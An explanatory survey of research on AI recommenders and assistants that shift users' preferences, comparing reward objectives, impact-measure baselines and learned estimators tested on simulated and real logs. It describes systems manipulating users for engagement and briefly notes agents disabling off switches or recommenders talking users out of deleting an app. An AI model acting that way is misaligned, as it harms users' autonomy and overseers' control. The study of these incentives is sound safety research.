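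Privileged reward evaluates every outcome by the preferences of one chosen cognitive state, such as the one a person would have with full knowledge and no cognitive biases. If designers choose the right state, the system behaves well, but choosing it is the problem they set out to solve. The choice also doesn't prevent the system from moving the person out of that state. A system that serves the preferences of ambitious Derek still changes him into someone with different preferences.

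### Shorter and longer horizons

The argument for myopic reward is that a system that ignores the future gains nothing by changing future preferences. Myopic reward works for original Bob, who dislikes the content from the moment he sees it, but fails for Derek, whose current self welcomes the encouragement. It also fails for clickbait, which earns more reward now but leaves readers disillusioned later. Longer horizons can fix the clickbait problem, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring them.

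But no horizon is safe in general. In one constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step, while influencing the person loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 5 steps to 10 would therefore introduce the incentive to influence the person, and lengthening it further to 20 would remove it.

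It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but based each choice on its predicted effect on watch time over the whole session. Each new version of such a system learns from sessions that the previous version shaped. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that, under idealized conditions, repeated retraining converges on the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find.

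### Forbidding influence, or requiring unanimity

Under constrained real-time reward, the AI system considers only policies that let the person's preferences develop exactly as they would if it did nothing, and chooses the one with the highest real-time reward. This protects both Bob and Derek, but it would also forbid a tutor from getting a pupil to like mathematics.

ParetoUD allows some influence. A policy passes its test if it is unambiguously desirable (UD), meaning that every version of the person who could come about rates it at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system picks a Pareto-efficient one, so no other passing policy is better for one version and at least as good for the others. Pettigrew requires approval before and after a change, and ParetoUD extends this requirement to many steps and to versions of the person who may never exist. Any possible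 version can veto a policy, so the more ways a person could turn out, the fewer policies pass.

The different versions of a person can sometimes agree on which outcome is worst. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is the worst outcome. ParetoUD therefore allows an assistant to push Taylor into either career, but it gives no basis for choosing between them.

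Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe caution as ParetoUD's main weakness, but Charlie's case suggests another, because ParetoUD selects the policy that frightens him into drinking two units. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one. Each version's own anxiety appears to be the same whichever policy it rates, so it doesn't affect the comparison, although only one of the policies makes Charlie anxious. The paper describes this result as hard to assess. The model's reward functions rate actions and their effects on the world, but they can't directly rate a move from one cognitive state to another. The paper acknowledges this limitation and suggests that a future version could include such ratings, which would let Charlie object to being scared.

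### How much depends on the toy examples

The authors describe their examples as existence proofs. Each of the eight objectives fails in at least one setting, which is enough to refute the claim that it is safe everywhere. The examples can't show how often these failures would happen with real people, or rule out another objective that works. The comparison of Bob with Diana and her AI trainer is the broader argument, because the two cases have the same mathematical structure.

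The paper also lists the best policy under each objective for five examples (Bob, Derek, clickbait, Diana and Charlie) and judges whether it is acceptable, while warning that readers may disagree. Its verdicts differ a good deal between objectives. It judges the result of real-time reward clearly bad only for Bob. For constrained real-time reward, it judges three results good and two more or less good. The complaint that constrained real-time reward is too cautious therefore rests less on these examples than on the fact that people use tutoring and therapy programs in order to change.

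The examples probably also exaggerate the caution. Bob's system has only two actions, and one of them is influence, so a ban on influence leaves only inaction. A recommender with thousands of items could often serve someone better without affecting her tastes much. The constraint as written would still be too strict, because it requires an exact match with inaction and almost any recommendation changes a person a little. A constraint with some tolerance, or a penalty that grows with the size of the change, would be less restrictive, but designers would have to decide how much change to allow.

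The model assumes that designers know every reachable reward function and how people move between them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the question of whose preferences count stays open even with perfect knowledge. The question does stay open, but knowing more about θ could make particular cases easier. Influenced Bob's scores presumably rest on false beliefs. The paper mentions the option of scoring each step as he would if his beliefs were correct, and doing so might remove much of the case for converting him. Designers would then have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is easier for some conspiracy theories than for politics in general.

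### What counts as doing nothing

Natural-shifts reward, constrained real-time reward, ParetoUD and the definition of influence all need an inaction policy. Inaction is harder to define for a home page, which has to show something, than for a chatbot, which can stay silent. In the clickbait example, the paper treats ordinary news as inaction, a choice it describes as somewhat arbitrary. The choice matters a lot because if the platform's default were clickbait, the reader's "natural" course would be to become disillusioned, and constrained real-time reward would require the system to disillusion her at the same pace.

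The authors reply that inaction is still a useful concept for theoretical analysis, and that designers have more reason to be careful if nobody can say what inaction would mean for a given system. The formulas for the other five objectives don't mention inaction, so their failures with Bob and Derek would remain even if the concept proved useless in practice.

### Acceptable trade-offs and later responses

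Carroll, Foote and colleagues suspect that there is no definitive notion of optimality for people whose preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might still make acceptable trade-offs. People help friends whose wants change, usually in ways that others find acceptable, without a theory of optimal help. Societies also make collective decisions despite proofs that no method of combining different people's preferences meets every reasonable requirement.

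The comparison with friends is encouraging, but it leaves out optimization. A friend doesn't search through thousands of strategies for the one that scores highest on a formula, and it takes that kind of search to discover that upsetting Bob once will lead to a higher score later. The paper also assumes that designers care only about users' welfare, but companies have other incentives.

Kanwal and Tran build on the DR-MDP but object that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real settings. They say this is because inaction leaves the person's rewards unchanged, which isn't quite right, since people can also change under inaction. Inaction always passes because ParetoUD compares it with itself.

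Their alternative is to maximize an estimate of a person's well-being over the whole interaction, subject to limits on how the system may change her. One limit has the form Σₜ γᵗDₜ ≤ ε, where Dₜ measures how much her immediate wants, goals, identity and values conflict at step t, γ can discount later conflict, and ε is the most conflict designers will tolerate. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole course of events, judged by her preferences at the end.

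A thoroughly converted Bob would probably satisfy both limits, because he is at peace with himself and glad of what happened. The limit on later dissatisfaction therefore has the same weakness as final reward. Protecting Bob would depend on the scheme's other limits, which cover manipulation and distorted beliefs. Kanwal and Tran offer the scheme as a starting point, and its results would depend heavily on how designers set each tolerance.

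*Moral Change or Noise?* raises the question of whose preferences count with data from people whose moral judgements changed between sessions. In two of its groups, people gradually based their decisions on fewer features of the scenarios. They may have been working out what they thought, or they may have stopped considering all the information they were given, in which case their earlier answers are the better guide.

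## What to compare a changed person with

Every penalty on preference shifts depends on its baseline. Researchers also had to choose a baseline when they tried to stop robots and game-playing agents from breaking things on the way to a goal. They developed impact measures, which score how far an agent has changed its surroundings. A preference-shift penalty is an impact measure applied to someone's mind. Carroll and colleagues note that their "safe shifts" correspond to the baseline in this older work.

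Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts. One is the baseline state, and the other is a deviation measure, a formula for how far the current state is from the baseline. At each step, the agent receives

r − β · d(current state; baseline state),

where r is the reward for the task, d is the deviation and β sets how much the deviation counts. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the weight as a third design choice and discusses why all three are difficult in practice.

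With a suitable β, an agent will walk around a vase, because smashing it saves only a little time, but will still break eggs for an omelette, because the omelette earns a large reward. That large reward shows that the agent's designers want the eggs broken. This reasoning works poorly for recommenders, because a large reward in clicks doesn't show that anybody wanted the user's tastes to change.

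### The starting state and interference

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. With two of the three deviation measures in the paper, agents that used this baseline took the dish off the belt before the customer could eat it. Preventing a change that would have happened anyway is called interference.

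In an invented example of interference, a gambler's interest in betting, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.8 when he joins a video service. Without the service, he would gradually tire of betting and his interest would fall to 0.4. If the service shows him enough betting clips to hold his interest at 0.8, his measured shift from the starting state is zero. If it lets his interest fall to 0.4, the measured shift is 0.4 and the service is penalized. If the shift is instead measured from what his interest would have been without the service, it is 0.4 in the first case and zero in the second.

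*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this problem. The test sets the task reward to zero, so that only the impact score counts. If some policy then scores better than the baseline policy, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The service fails this test because, even with no clicks to gain, it would do best by keeping the gambler interested in betting. Carroll and colleagues call initial preferences a "very crude" proposal for safe shifts, and relying on them alone carries the same risk of lock-in as initial reward.

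### Four baselines for one reader

The inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing from the start. It solves the sushi restaurant problem, because the customer eats the sushi in the baseline too. Krakovna and colleagues stress in their 2020 paper that this baseline represents what happens by default, which may be bad. It is meant to avoid penalizing the agent for outcomes it didn't cause.

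Designers could interpret "nothing" in several ways for a service that has to show something. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a reader's interest in a topic starts at 0.20 and reaches 0.60 after a year under a platform's policy.

| Baseline | Her interest after a year under the baseline | Measured shift |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| No service | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Random feed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
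| Chronological feed | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The measured shift for the same reader under the same policy ranges from 0.10 to 0.40, depending on the baseline. If a regulator allowed shifts of up to 0.20, the platform would comply only if the shift were measured against the chronological baseline, so it would have good reason to argue for that one.

Which baseline to use depends on the question. Compared with her starting state, she has changed by 0.40. Of this, 0.15 would have happened without the service, 0.15 comes from having a chronological feed, and 0.10 comes from the platform's ranking. An engineer choosing between ranking methods may only need the last figure, while a parent deciding whether a child should have the app would want to know the whole 0.25 that comes from using it.

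The random feed is harder to interpret. Carroll and colleagues would ideally know how preferences would develop if people could see and process all the available content. No one can do this, so they approximate it with a random recommender, which at least removes the policy's control over what people see. But in the example, a random feed leaves the reader less interested in the topic than she would be with no service, perhaps because it fills her evenings with other things. A random feed also reflects the catalogue, so if half of a site's videos are celebrity clips, about half of the feed will be too.

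Chronological feeds have a similar weakness. They favour accounts that post often, and a reader may follow many of those accounts because an earlier recommender suggested them. Using "no service" as the comparison also has a problem, because someone without one video app will probably spend some of that time on another. Chatbot experiments have the same difficulty with control groups, since people who don't talk to the chatbot do something else instead.

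Chance causes trouble with any of these baselines. Suppose the 0.35 in the table is an average. One reader in ten makes a friend who loves the topic and ends the year at 0.80, and the other nine end at 0.30. A penalty for distance from 0.35 would give the platform a reason to dampen the enthusiasm of the reader who made the friend. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a person who walks into a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. They would like to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened given the same luck. A simulator can do this by reusing its random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do it outside a simulator.

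### Offsetting and the stepwise baseline

The inaction baseline can also cause a failure called offsetting, in which an agent undoes a good effect to return to the baseline. In another of the 2018 simulations, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. With most of the deviation measures, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its reward and put the vase back.

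In an equivalent invented case, a coaching app earns 2 points, once, for ridding a smoker of his craving. His craving would have stayed 0.5 higher without the app, so the app loses 0.5 points for each month the difference lasts. If it removes the craving and then leaves him alone for the next 12 months, it scores 2 − 12 × 0.5 = −4. If it removes the craving and revives it after a month, it scores 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Doing nothing scores 0, so the app does best by reviving the craving after a month.

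*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline to prevent this. At each step, it compares what the agent did with what would have happened if it had done nothing *at that step*. The app now loses 0.5 once, when the craving goes, and scores 1.5 if it then leaves the smoker alone. Reviving the craving would be a new deviation, with another penalty of 0.5.

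The stepwise baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing would no longer save it. Researchers therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate the future with and without the latest action, assuming the agent does nothing afterwards. Applying inaction rollouts to people would require a good model of how they develop when left alone.

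Even with rollouts, the stepwise baseline may give an agent no reason to prevent damage it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent opens the door to go to the shops. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the broken vase is part of the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, a news app might answer a reader's question about a vaccine rumour with an article that will make her fearful over the coming weeks unless she also sees a follow-up. Once she has read the article, her fear is the default, so the app has no reason to show her the follow-up.

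For this reason, the 2020 paper returns to comparing with inaction from the start. To prevent harmful offsetting, it suggests rewarding the agent for as long as a good result lasts. If the coaching app earned 1 point for every month without the craving, leaving the smoker alone would score 12 − 6 = 6, and reviving the craving after a month would score 0.5. This works when designers can say which change they want. A general recommender has no list of approved changes, and its reward for clicks doesn't show which changes belong on one.

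The stepwise baseline has another weakness, which Krakovna and colleagues illustrate with a car on a winding road. At any moment, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a lonely user who has come to depend on it. If its sudden silence would leave him distraught, a reply that leaves him equally distraught counts as having no impact.

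Turner and colleagues describe what each baseline assumes about the world. The starting state assumes that things are already arranged well, inaction assumes that they will become so if left alone, and the stepwise baseline assumes that people and other processes keep rearranging them as the agent acts. Applied to a reader, these assumptions would be that she already wants the right things, that she will come to want them by herself, or that she will keep correcting what she wants while the platform influences her. The last assumption is least plausible when the content teaches people to distrust corrections.

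### Measuring how far someone has moved

Deviation is easy to calculate from a single interest score, but people have many preferences. An obvious measure of how far a whole state is from the baseline is how hard it would be to get back, which Krakovna and colleagues call unreachability. It reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. People can't forget experiences at will, so they can never return exactly to an earlier state of mind. Unreachability would therefore give the same maximum score to an enjoyable evening watching a film and to a year of indoctrination.

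Relative reachability instead measures how many options the agent has closed off. The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there and falls towards 0 the longer it would take to get there. For a current state c, a baseline b and N possible states, the measure is

d(c; b) = (1/N) Σ_y max(R(b; y) − R(c; y), 0).

Suppose a person could come to love gardening, poetry or betting, and all three have reachability 0.9 in the baseline. After a year of betting clips, the reachabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 1. The losses are 0.3, 0.6 and 0, so the deviation, their average, is 0.3. The gain for betting doesn't count, because the formula includes only losses.

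Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces possible states with auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the best total reward the agent could get on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which the agent's designers normally divide by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) and multiply by a weight λ before subtracting it from the task reward.

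A recommender's auxiliary goals could be clicks on different topics. Suppose that after a month without personalization it could get 10 clicks each from gardening, poetry and celebrity news, and that after a month under its policy it could get 10, 4 and 16. The absolute changes add up to 12, and dividing by the total of 30 clicks gives 0.4. Counting only the decreases would give 0.2.

Turner and colleagues count increases in an agent's abilities as well as losses. An agent that avoids shutdown keeps abilities it would otherwise have lost, so a measure that counts only losses doesn't discourage it from doing so. Similarly, a recommender that talked a user out of deleting the app would keep its ability to earn clicks from her. Only a measure that counts increases would register this. But such a measure also penalizes welcome gains.

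In five small simulated worlds, the full version of AUP did not interfere, offset its own effects or disable the off switch. The version with a starting-state baseline interfered, the one with an inaction baseline offset its own good effect, and the one that counted only decreases disabled the off switch. As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals made agents cautious. Turner and colleagues attribute this to correlation between goals, since a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases.

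The correlation may be much weaker in minds. A depressed person may find almost every goal harder, so measuring his ability to achieve random goals would probably detect depression. But someone whose feed has reversed his politics can still cook, work and play football as well as before, so his ability to achieve most randomly chosen goals would change little.

The weight λ must also be chosen carefully. In Turner and colleagues' simulations, agents with λ above 1 never finished their task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP by adjusting λ while the agent runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. To apply this to preference shifts, someone would have to recognize the undesirable ones when they occur.

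### Why minds are harder than vases

A robot in a static room changes nothing if it stands still, but a recommender has no setting that leaves people unaffected. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reused Krueger and colleagues' news simulation and found that even completely random recommendations caused some drift. That simulation has drift built in, but the result shows that random recommendations are guaranteed to be neutral only if exposure doesn't change people. For their own method, Farquhar and colleagues list three sources for a baseline: a trusted policy, a rule for how preferences usually develop, or preferences held fixed.

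Earlier systems also affect the baseline. If an old recommender has already raised the reader's interest from 0.20 to 0.60, a comparison that starts today will use 0.60 as her original interest, even if the baseline is no service at all. Frequent updates make this worse. If twenty versions each raise her interest by 0.02 and each is compared only with its predecessor, no comparison will show a shift above 0.02, although the total is 0.40. Even an estimate of what she wanted when she joined would include any shifts that other platforms had already caused.

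People also influence each other. The reader may reach 0.35 without the service partly because her friends still use it and talk to her about what they see. If nobody used it, she might reach only 0.25, and the measured shift would rise from 0.25 to 0.35. A penalty computed by removing the service from one simulated user at a time would miss this effect through friends. Randomized experiments can miss it too, if people in the control group have friends in the treatment group.

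### Could the person go back?

Some changes can't be undone, so a measure that accounts for reversibility has an advantage over a simple distance between interests. A man who has come to distrust every source that might change his mind may have much the same list of interests as before, but he has lost far more than a pop fan who discovers jazz and can still enjoy pop. Relative reachability would distinguish these two cases if someone could estimate it.

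The definition needs changing first, because reachability in Krakovna and colleagues' formula depends on the best policy available to the *agent*. If the agent is a recommender, a former preference is reachable when the recommender could bring it back. The better the recommender is at manipulating people, the more reachable every preference becomes and the smaller the penalty. Making people more suggestible would add no penalty, since the formula ignores gains in reachability. For a person, reachability should depend on whether she could return to the former preference by her own efforts, or with help she would accept. This is close to Ammann's view that a legitimate change is one the person can slow, stop or redirect.

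Even with this change, the measure would count some good developments as losses. A former gambler who is now disgusted by betting has made his old preference hard to return to, probably on purpose. People who commit to a craft or a family also close off some of the other people they might have become. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but somebody would then have to decide which former selves are worth keeping within reach. The exact calculation also compares every pair of possible states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is feasible only in very simple simulated worlds.

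Reachability is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as the whole penalty. A platform could roughly check it by turning off personalization for a random group of users and seeing whether their interests move back towards what they were. If they don't, the change may be hard to reverse, or the users may like what they found.

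## Simulated tests of predicting preference shifts from interaction logs

Designers have to predict how preferences would develop under the new policy and under whichever baseline they choose, and they can't read either prediction directly from the logs. Krueger and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh and Evans, wrote the rules of preference change into their simulations by hand. Carroll and colleagues instead trained a neural network to learn those rules from logged slates and clicks. They assumed only the choice model, which links a person's preferences to what she picks.

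### From clicks to preferences

The network takes the slates a user has seen and the items she has picked, and outputs a belief, or probability distribution, over her possible current preferences. The logs don't record preferences to compare this belief with, so the choice model converts it into a probability for each item on the next slate. Training adjusts the network to give high probabilities to the items that users picked.

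The choice model is the conditional logit, a standard formula in economics. If a user with preferences u sees slate s, she picks item x with probability

P(x | s, u) = s(x) · exp(β · v(x, u)) / Σ_y s(y) · exp(β · v(y, u)),

where s(x) is the share of the slate that x takes up, v(x, u) is how much she values x, and β sets how consistently she picks what she values. With β at zero, her picks simply mirror the slate. With a high β, she nearly always takes her favourite. Since the network has only a belief b(u), its prediction is an average:

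P(x | s, history) = Σ_u b(u) · P(x | s, u).

The reader from the earlier example values dry reporting at 0.8 and lurid headlines at 0.2. If her slate has one article of each kind and β is 4, she picks the dry article with probability e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^0.8), or 0.92. If β is 1, the probability is 0.65.

Now suppose β is 4 and the network's prediction is still uncertain, with probability 0.7 on the preferences above and 0.3 on the same values swapped. The predicted probability of a dry pick is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.08 = 0.67. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual pick, so it is about 0.4 if she picks the dry article and 1.1 if she picks the lurid one.

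To forecast the effect of a policy that nobody has deployed, Carroll and colleagues run the trained network forward:

1. The network outputs a belief about the user's preferences, based on her history so far.
2. The new policy chooses a slate.
3. The program draws a pick at random from the predicted choice probabilities.
4. It adds the slate and the pick to her history, as if they had really happened, and returns to the first step.

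Each run gives one possible future, and averaging many runs gives a forecast of preferences at every step.

A penalty based on natural shifts also requires a counterfactual forecast that starts before users encountered the current policy. A second network uses a user's later clicks to estimate her initial preferences, and a third predicts how those preferences would have changed under the baseline policy.

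### The simulated users

Testing these estimates requires people whose true preferences are known, so Carroll and colleagues use simulated users. They represent each preference and each item as an angle on a circle, which they divide into 36 bins of 10 degrees. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 on the opposite side. The available content covers the circle evenly. A slate gives each bin a share, and the user always has to pick something.

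The users' initial preferences cluster around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20. Users' consistency, β, depends on their position on the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80 degrees and 4 at 270 degrees. By the choice formula, a user choosing from a slate spread evenly around the circle gets an average value of about 0.45 at 80 degrees and 0.86 at 270 degrees. A recommender that maximizes engagement therefore gains by moving users to 270 degrees, although they start much closer to 80.

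The rule for how preferences change comes from *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021) by Bernheim and colleagues, in which people partly choose what to want. The simulated users drift towards convenient preferences, which are those they expect the feed to satisfy. A user with preferences u gives each candidate u′ for her next preferences the score

V(u′) = E[0.9 · v(x, u) + 0.1 · v(x, u′)],

where x is the item she expects to end up with. She is more likely to adopt candidates with higher scores. The first term favours what she already values, and the second favours preferences that fit what she expects to get.

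The simulated user expects each kind of item to appear in future slates in proportion to the cube of its current share, which exaggerates the mix she has just seen. If three quarters of a slate is lurid and one quarter is dry, she expects 27 lurid items for every dry one, or 96% lurid. A recommender can therefore shift her preferences considerably by skewing the feed toward one kind of item.

The logs contain 10,000 trajectories of ten steps each, 7,500 for training and 2,500 for testing. In half of them, the logging policy chose at random among slates that each concentrate on one region of the circle. In the other half, it showed the even slate 80% of the time and a concentrated slate otherwise. The network is a small transformer, the architecture used in today's language models. It outputs a probability distribution made up of four bell-shaped curves on the circle.

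### Comparison with the best possible forecast

A hidden Markov model describes a process whose state can't be seen directly but produces evidence at each step. In the simulation, the hidden state is the user's preferences and her expectations about the feed, and the evidence is the slates and picks. The model is "non-homogeneous" because the slate affects how the state changes, so the rule for that change varies from step to step.

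Someone who knows all the rules can calculate the best possible belief by repeating two steps. The first updates the belief using the latest pick. In the two-item example, a dry pick raises the probability that the reader prefers dry reporting from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.92 / 0.67 ≈ 0.96. The second applies the rule for how preferences change. If the slate makes a tenth of dry readers switch to lurid headlines and nobody switches back, the probability falls to 0.96 × 0.9 ≈ 0.87. Carroll and colleagues call this calculation the oracle, because it uses the true rules of preference change, which the network has to learn.

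On the held-out trajectories, the network predicted users' next preferences and picks about as well as the oracle. Its estimates of initial preferences had a slightly higher loss than the oracle's but also very slightly higher accuracy, which Carroll and colleagues attribute to chance. The network was somewhat worse at predicting what the same users would have wanted under a random recommender. Those predictions depend on an imperfect estimate of each user's initial preferences, and the random recommender differs from the policies that produced the logs.

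In another test, the researchers gave the network a choice model with the wrong values of β. Its predictions remained similar to the oracle's, though larger errors in β made them worse. The mistake was fairly mild because the formula still had the right form. When a simulated user picks from an even slate, her picks centre on her true preference whatever β is, so a network with the wrong β can still find roughly the right angle.

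The researchers also forecast natural shifts, using the random recommender as the policy. They simulated 1,000 trajectories from the network without any past clicks and plotted them beside the true preferences of 1,000 users. The plots look similar, with most of the cohort drifting towards one region of the circle. This similarity is encouraging for forecasts about a population, but errors about individuals can cancel out in such a plot.

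### Policies outside the logs

The natural-shift forecast tests a policy that is very close to the training data, although Carroll and colleagues present it as evidence that the network generalizes to policies it wasn't trained on. The random recommender always shows the even slate, which also makes up about 40% of the slates in the logs. If the logging policy drew each slate independently, about 400 of the 7,500 training trajectories contain only that slate, so they look exactly like the trajectories the network had to forecast.

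The researchers chose this mixture to represent a platform whose earlier policies resemble the one it considers safe. This case is reasonable to study because a platform could show nearly random slates to a few users, but it is an easier test than predicting the effects of an unfamiliar policy.

The always-even slate also simplified the counterfactual predictions. Because the random recommender ignores clicks, the network could predict users' preferences at any step without simulating each pick. A baseline that responds to clicks would require the full procedure, which the researchers describe but didn't use in that form.

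The difficulty is clearer for a policy trained to maximize long-run engagement. Carroll and colleagues scored the items its users picked by the preferences those users would have had under the random recommender. The true total was −1.09, but the learned model estimated 2.05. The model still ranked this policy below one trained with a preference-shift penalty, so it may be good enough for comparing policies even when its absolute estimates are wrong.

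With real data, the quality of the predictions depends heavily on how varied the past policies were. Carroll and colleagues hope that companies' logs come from many different policies. Public datasets can be less varied than they look. *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023) examines a film-rating dataset widely used in recommender research. New users of the MovieLens site must rate 15 films from a restricted pool of mostly well-known ones before they can use the full system, which offers several recommendation algorithms. Such data can't show much about how people's tastes would develop if they saw obscure films first.

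### Different preferences, same clicks

Even with more varied logs, different preferences can produce the same choices. In the two-item example, the network's uncertain belief gave a 0.67 probability of the reader picking the dry item. A belief that put all its probability on the reader valuing dry reporting only 0.17 more than lurid headlines would have given almost the same prediction, so a single click can't show which belief is right.

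A second click helps tell the two cases apart if her preferences stay the same. Under the uncertain belief, one dry pick raises the predicted probability of another to 0.89, whereas for the nearly indifferent reader it stays at 0.67. But if her preferences can change between clicks, an indifferent reader who is developing a taste for dry reporting could produce the same rise. The network has to infer both people's preferences and how those preferences change from the same short sequence of clicks.

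Strength of preference is also hard to separate from consistency of choice. The formula multiplies the values by β, so a reader with a gap of 0.6 between the two kinds of article and a β of 1 behaves exactly like a reader with a gap of 0.15 and a β of 4. If a reader's clicks become more predictable, she may have developed a stronger preference or may be choosing more carefully. The simulation avoids this problem by giving every preference the same strength and supplying β in advance. On a real platform, the size of the penalty would depend on which explanation was correct.

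Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the correct belief may be impossible to identify. They report that this caused no problem in their experiments, because restricting beliefs to a few bell-shaped curves was enough to steer the network towards good ones. That restriction suits users whose preferences lie on a circle, but nobody knows what the equivalent would be for real people.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that some assumption about choice is almost unavoidable, because the choice model is hard to learn from the data too. The Baum-Welch algorithm is a standard method for learning both how a hidden state changes and how it produces the observations. But they note that it assumes linear changes and a known number of hidden dimensions, neither of which is realistic for people's minds.

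Real people can violate the logit model's assumptions in several ways. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) studies users who change their behaviour to influence later recommendations, for example by giving a song a thumbs-up just to get more songs like it. If a listener does this with folk songs, the logit model will overestimate how much she values folk.

People may also not know what they like until they try it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) models consumers who learn their preferences from past experience, and shows how a provider can help or distort this learning by choosing what they see. A listener who hears folk for the first time and then plays it every day may have discovered a taste she already had. The logit model assumes that she knew her preferences all along, so it would treat the discovery as a change in preference.

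Asking people directly could help separate discovery from a change in tastes. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024) contains users' beliefs about films they hadn't seen. If a listener said she expected to dislike folk and then played it constantly, that would suggest she had discovered she liked it, although her tastes could also have changed. The dataset covers only part of the catalogue, and people who answer such questions may differ from those who don't.

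### What prediction error can reveal

Carroll and colleagues partly answer the objection that nobody can check a choice model without seeing preferences. In their simulation, choice models closer to the truth also predicted held-out choices better. Engineers could therefore try several choice models on real logs and keep the one with the lowest prediction loss. This sensible approach would expose some serious mistakes. For example, a model that ignores how prominently each item is displayed would probably predict clicks badly.

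But two models that predict the same clicks have equal losses, even if users' preferences change in one model and stay fixed in the other. Predicting clicks well under old policies also doesn't guarantee accuracy under a new one. A music service could partly check this by forecasting the effects of a new policy and then trying the policy on a small random group of users. Even if the forecast were accurate, the service might still be wrong about what people want, because the test only measures what they play.

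### Later work with real logs

*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) distinguishes between models of preference change taken from existing theory and those learned from data. It gives two examples of learned models, the estimator of Carroll and colleagues and *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), which deals mainly with causes of change other than the recommendations.

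Netflix has since fitted a similarly structured model to its own data. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) uses 35 days of viewing by about two million US users, who had around 7,000 titles available. A network turns each user's viewing history into a current preference state, and a logit model turns that state into the probability of watching each title. Recommended titles get a bonus that depends on their place on the page. Unlike the simulated users, Netflix's users can also choose to watch nothing.

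Zielnicki and colleagues also tested their predictions in a randomized experiment. For five weeks, they made some kinds of title more prominent and others less so, in eight groups of about a million users each. They then measured where viewing went when a title became less prominent. The model's predictions correlated with the results at 0.86 and explained 73% of the variation. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to past clicks, because the model predicted how real people's choices would respond to different recommendations. But this accuracy required a lot of data, and with only 1% of the users, the share of variation explained was nearly 60% lower.

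However, the experiment tested predictions about what people watch, not how their tastes change. Someone who keeps choosing sports films may have acquired the taste by watching them or may always have had it, and estimating induced shifts requires telling these two explanations apart. Zielnicki and colleagues say that random variation in recommendations helps to identify the effect of past viewing, but that they care more about modelling how preferences evolve than about separating the two explanations.

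A large experiment in India shows how hard that separation can be. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2025) replaced personalized recommendations with random posts for two million users of a short-video platform and left six million others with the usual feed. The random feed is close to the random baseline that Carroll and colleagues simulated. Average time on the platform fell by 35% over a month. The simulated users couldn't respond this way because they had to keep choosing items.

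The users with random feeds saw and shared fewer toxic posts, but became 18% more likely to share the ones they did see. In a model with changing preferences, this could look like a growing taste for such posts. Kalra explains this increase with a model in which preferences stay fixed and people look for what they already like. A survey supports this explanation, at least for political attitudes, which didn't differ between the groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences as small as five percentage points. Even with two million people on random feeds, Kalra couldn't directly estimate how much exposure influences sharing. Over time, every random feed contains about the same proportion of toxic posts, so exposure varied too little.

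Lasting changes in behaviour can also come from the recommender. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which a short-video platform promoted clips of celebrities urging people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign, and engagement stayed higher for weeks afterwards. Their explanation is that users' reactions revealed an interest in celebrity content that the system had underestimated, so the system kept recommending more of it.

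Someone who looked only at the clicks might conclude that the campaign had given people a new taste for celebrities. The estimator of Carroll and colleagues has some protection against this mistake because it takes the slates as input, so it can attribute a change in clicks to a change in what the platform offered. It therefore needs logs that record what people saw as well as what they clicked.

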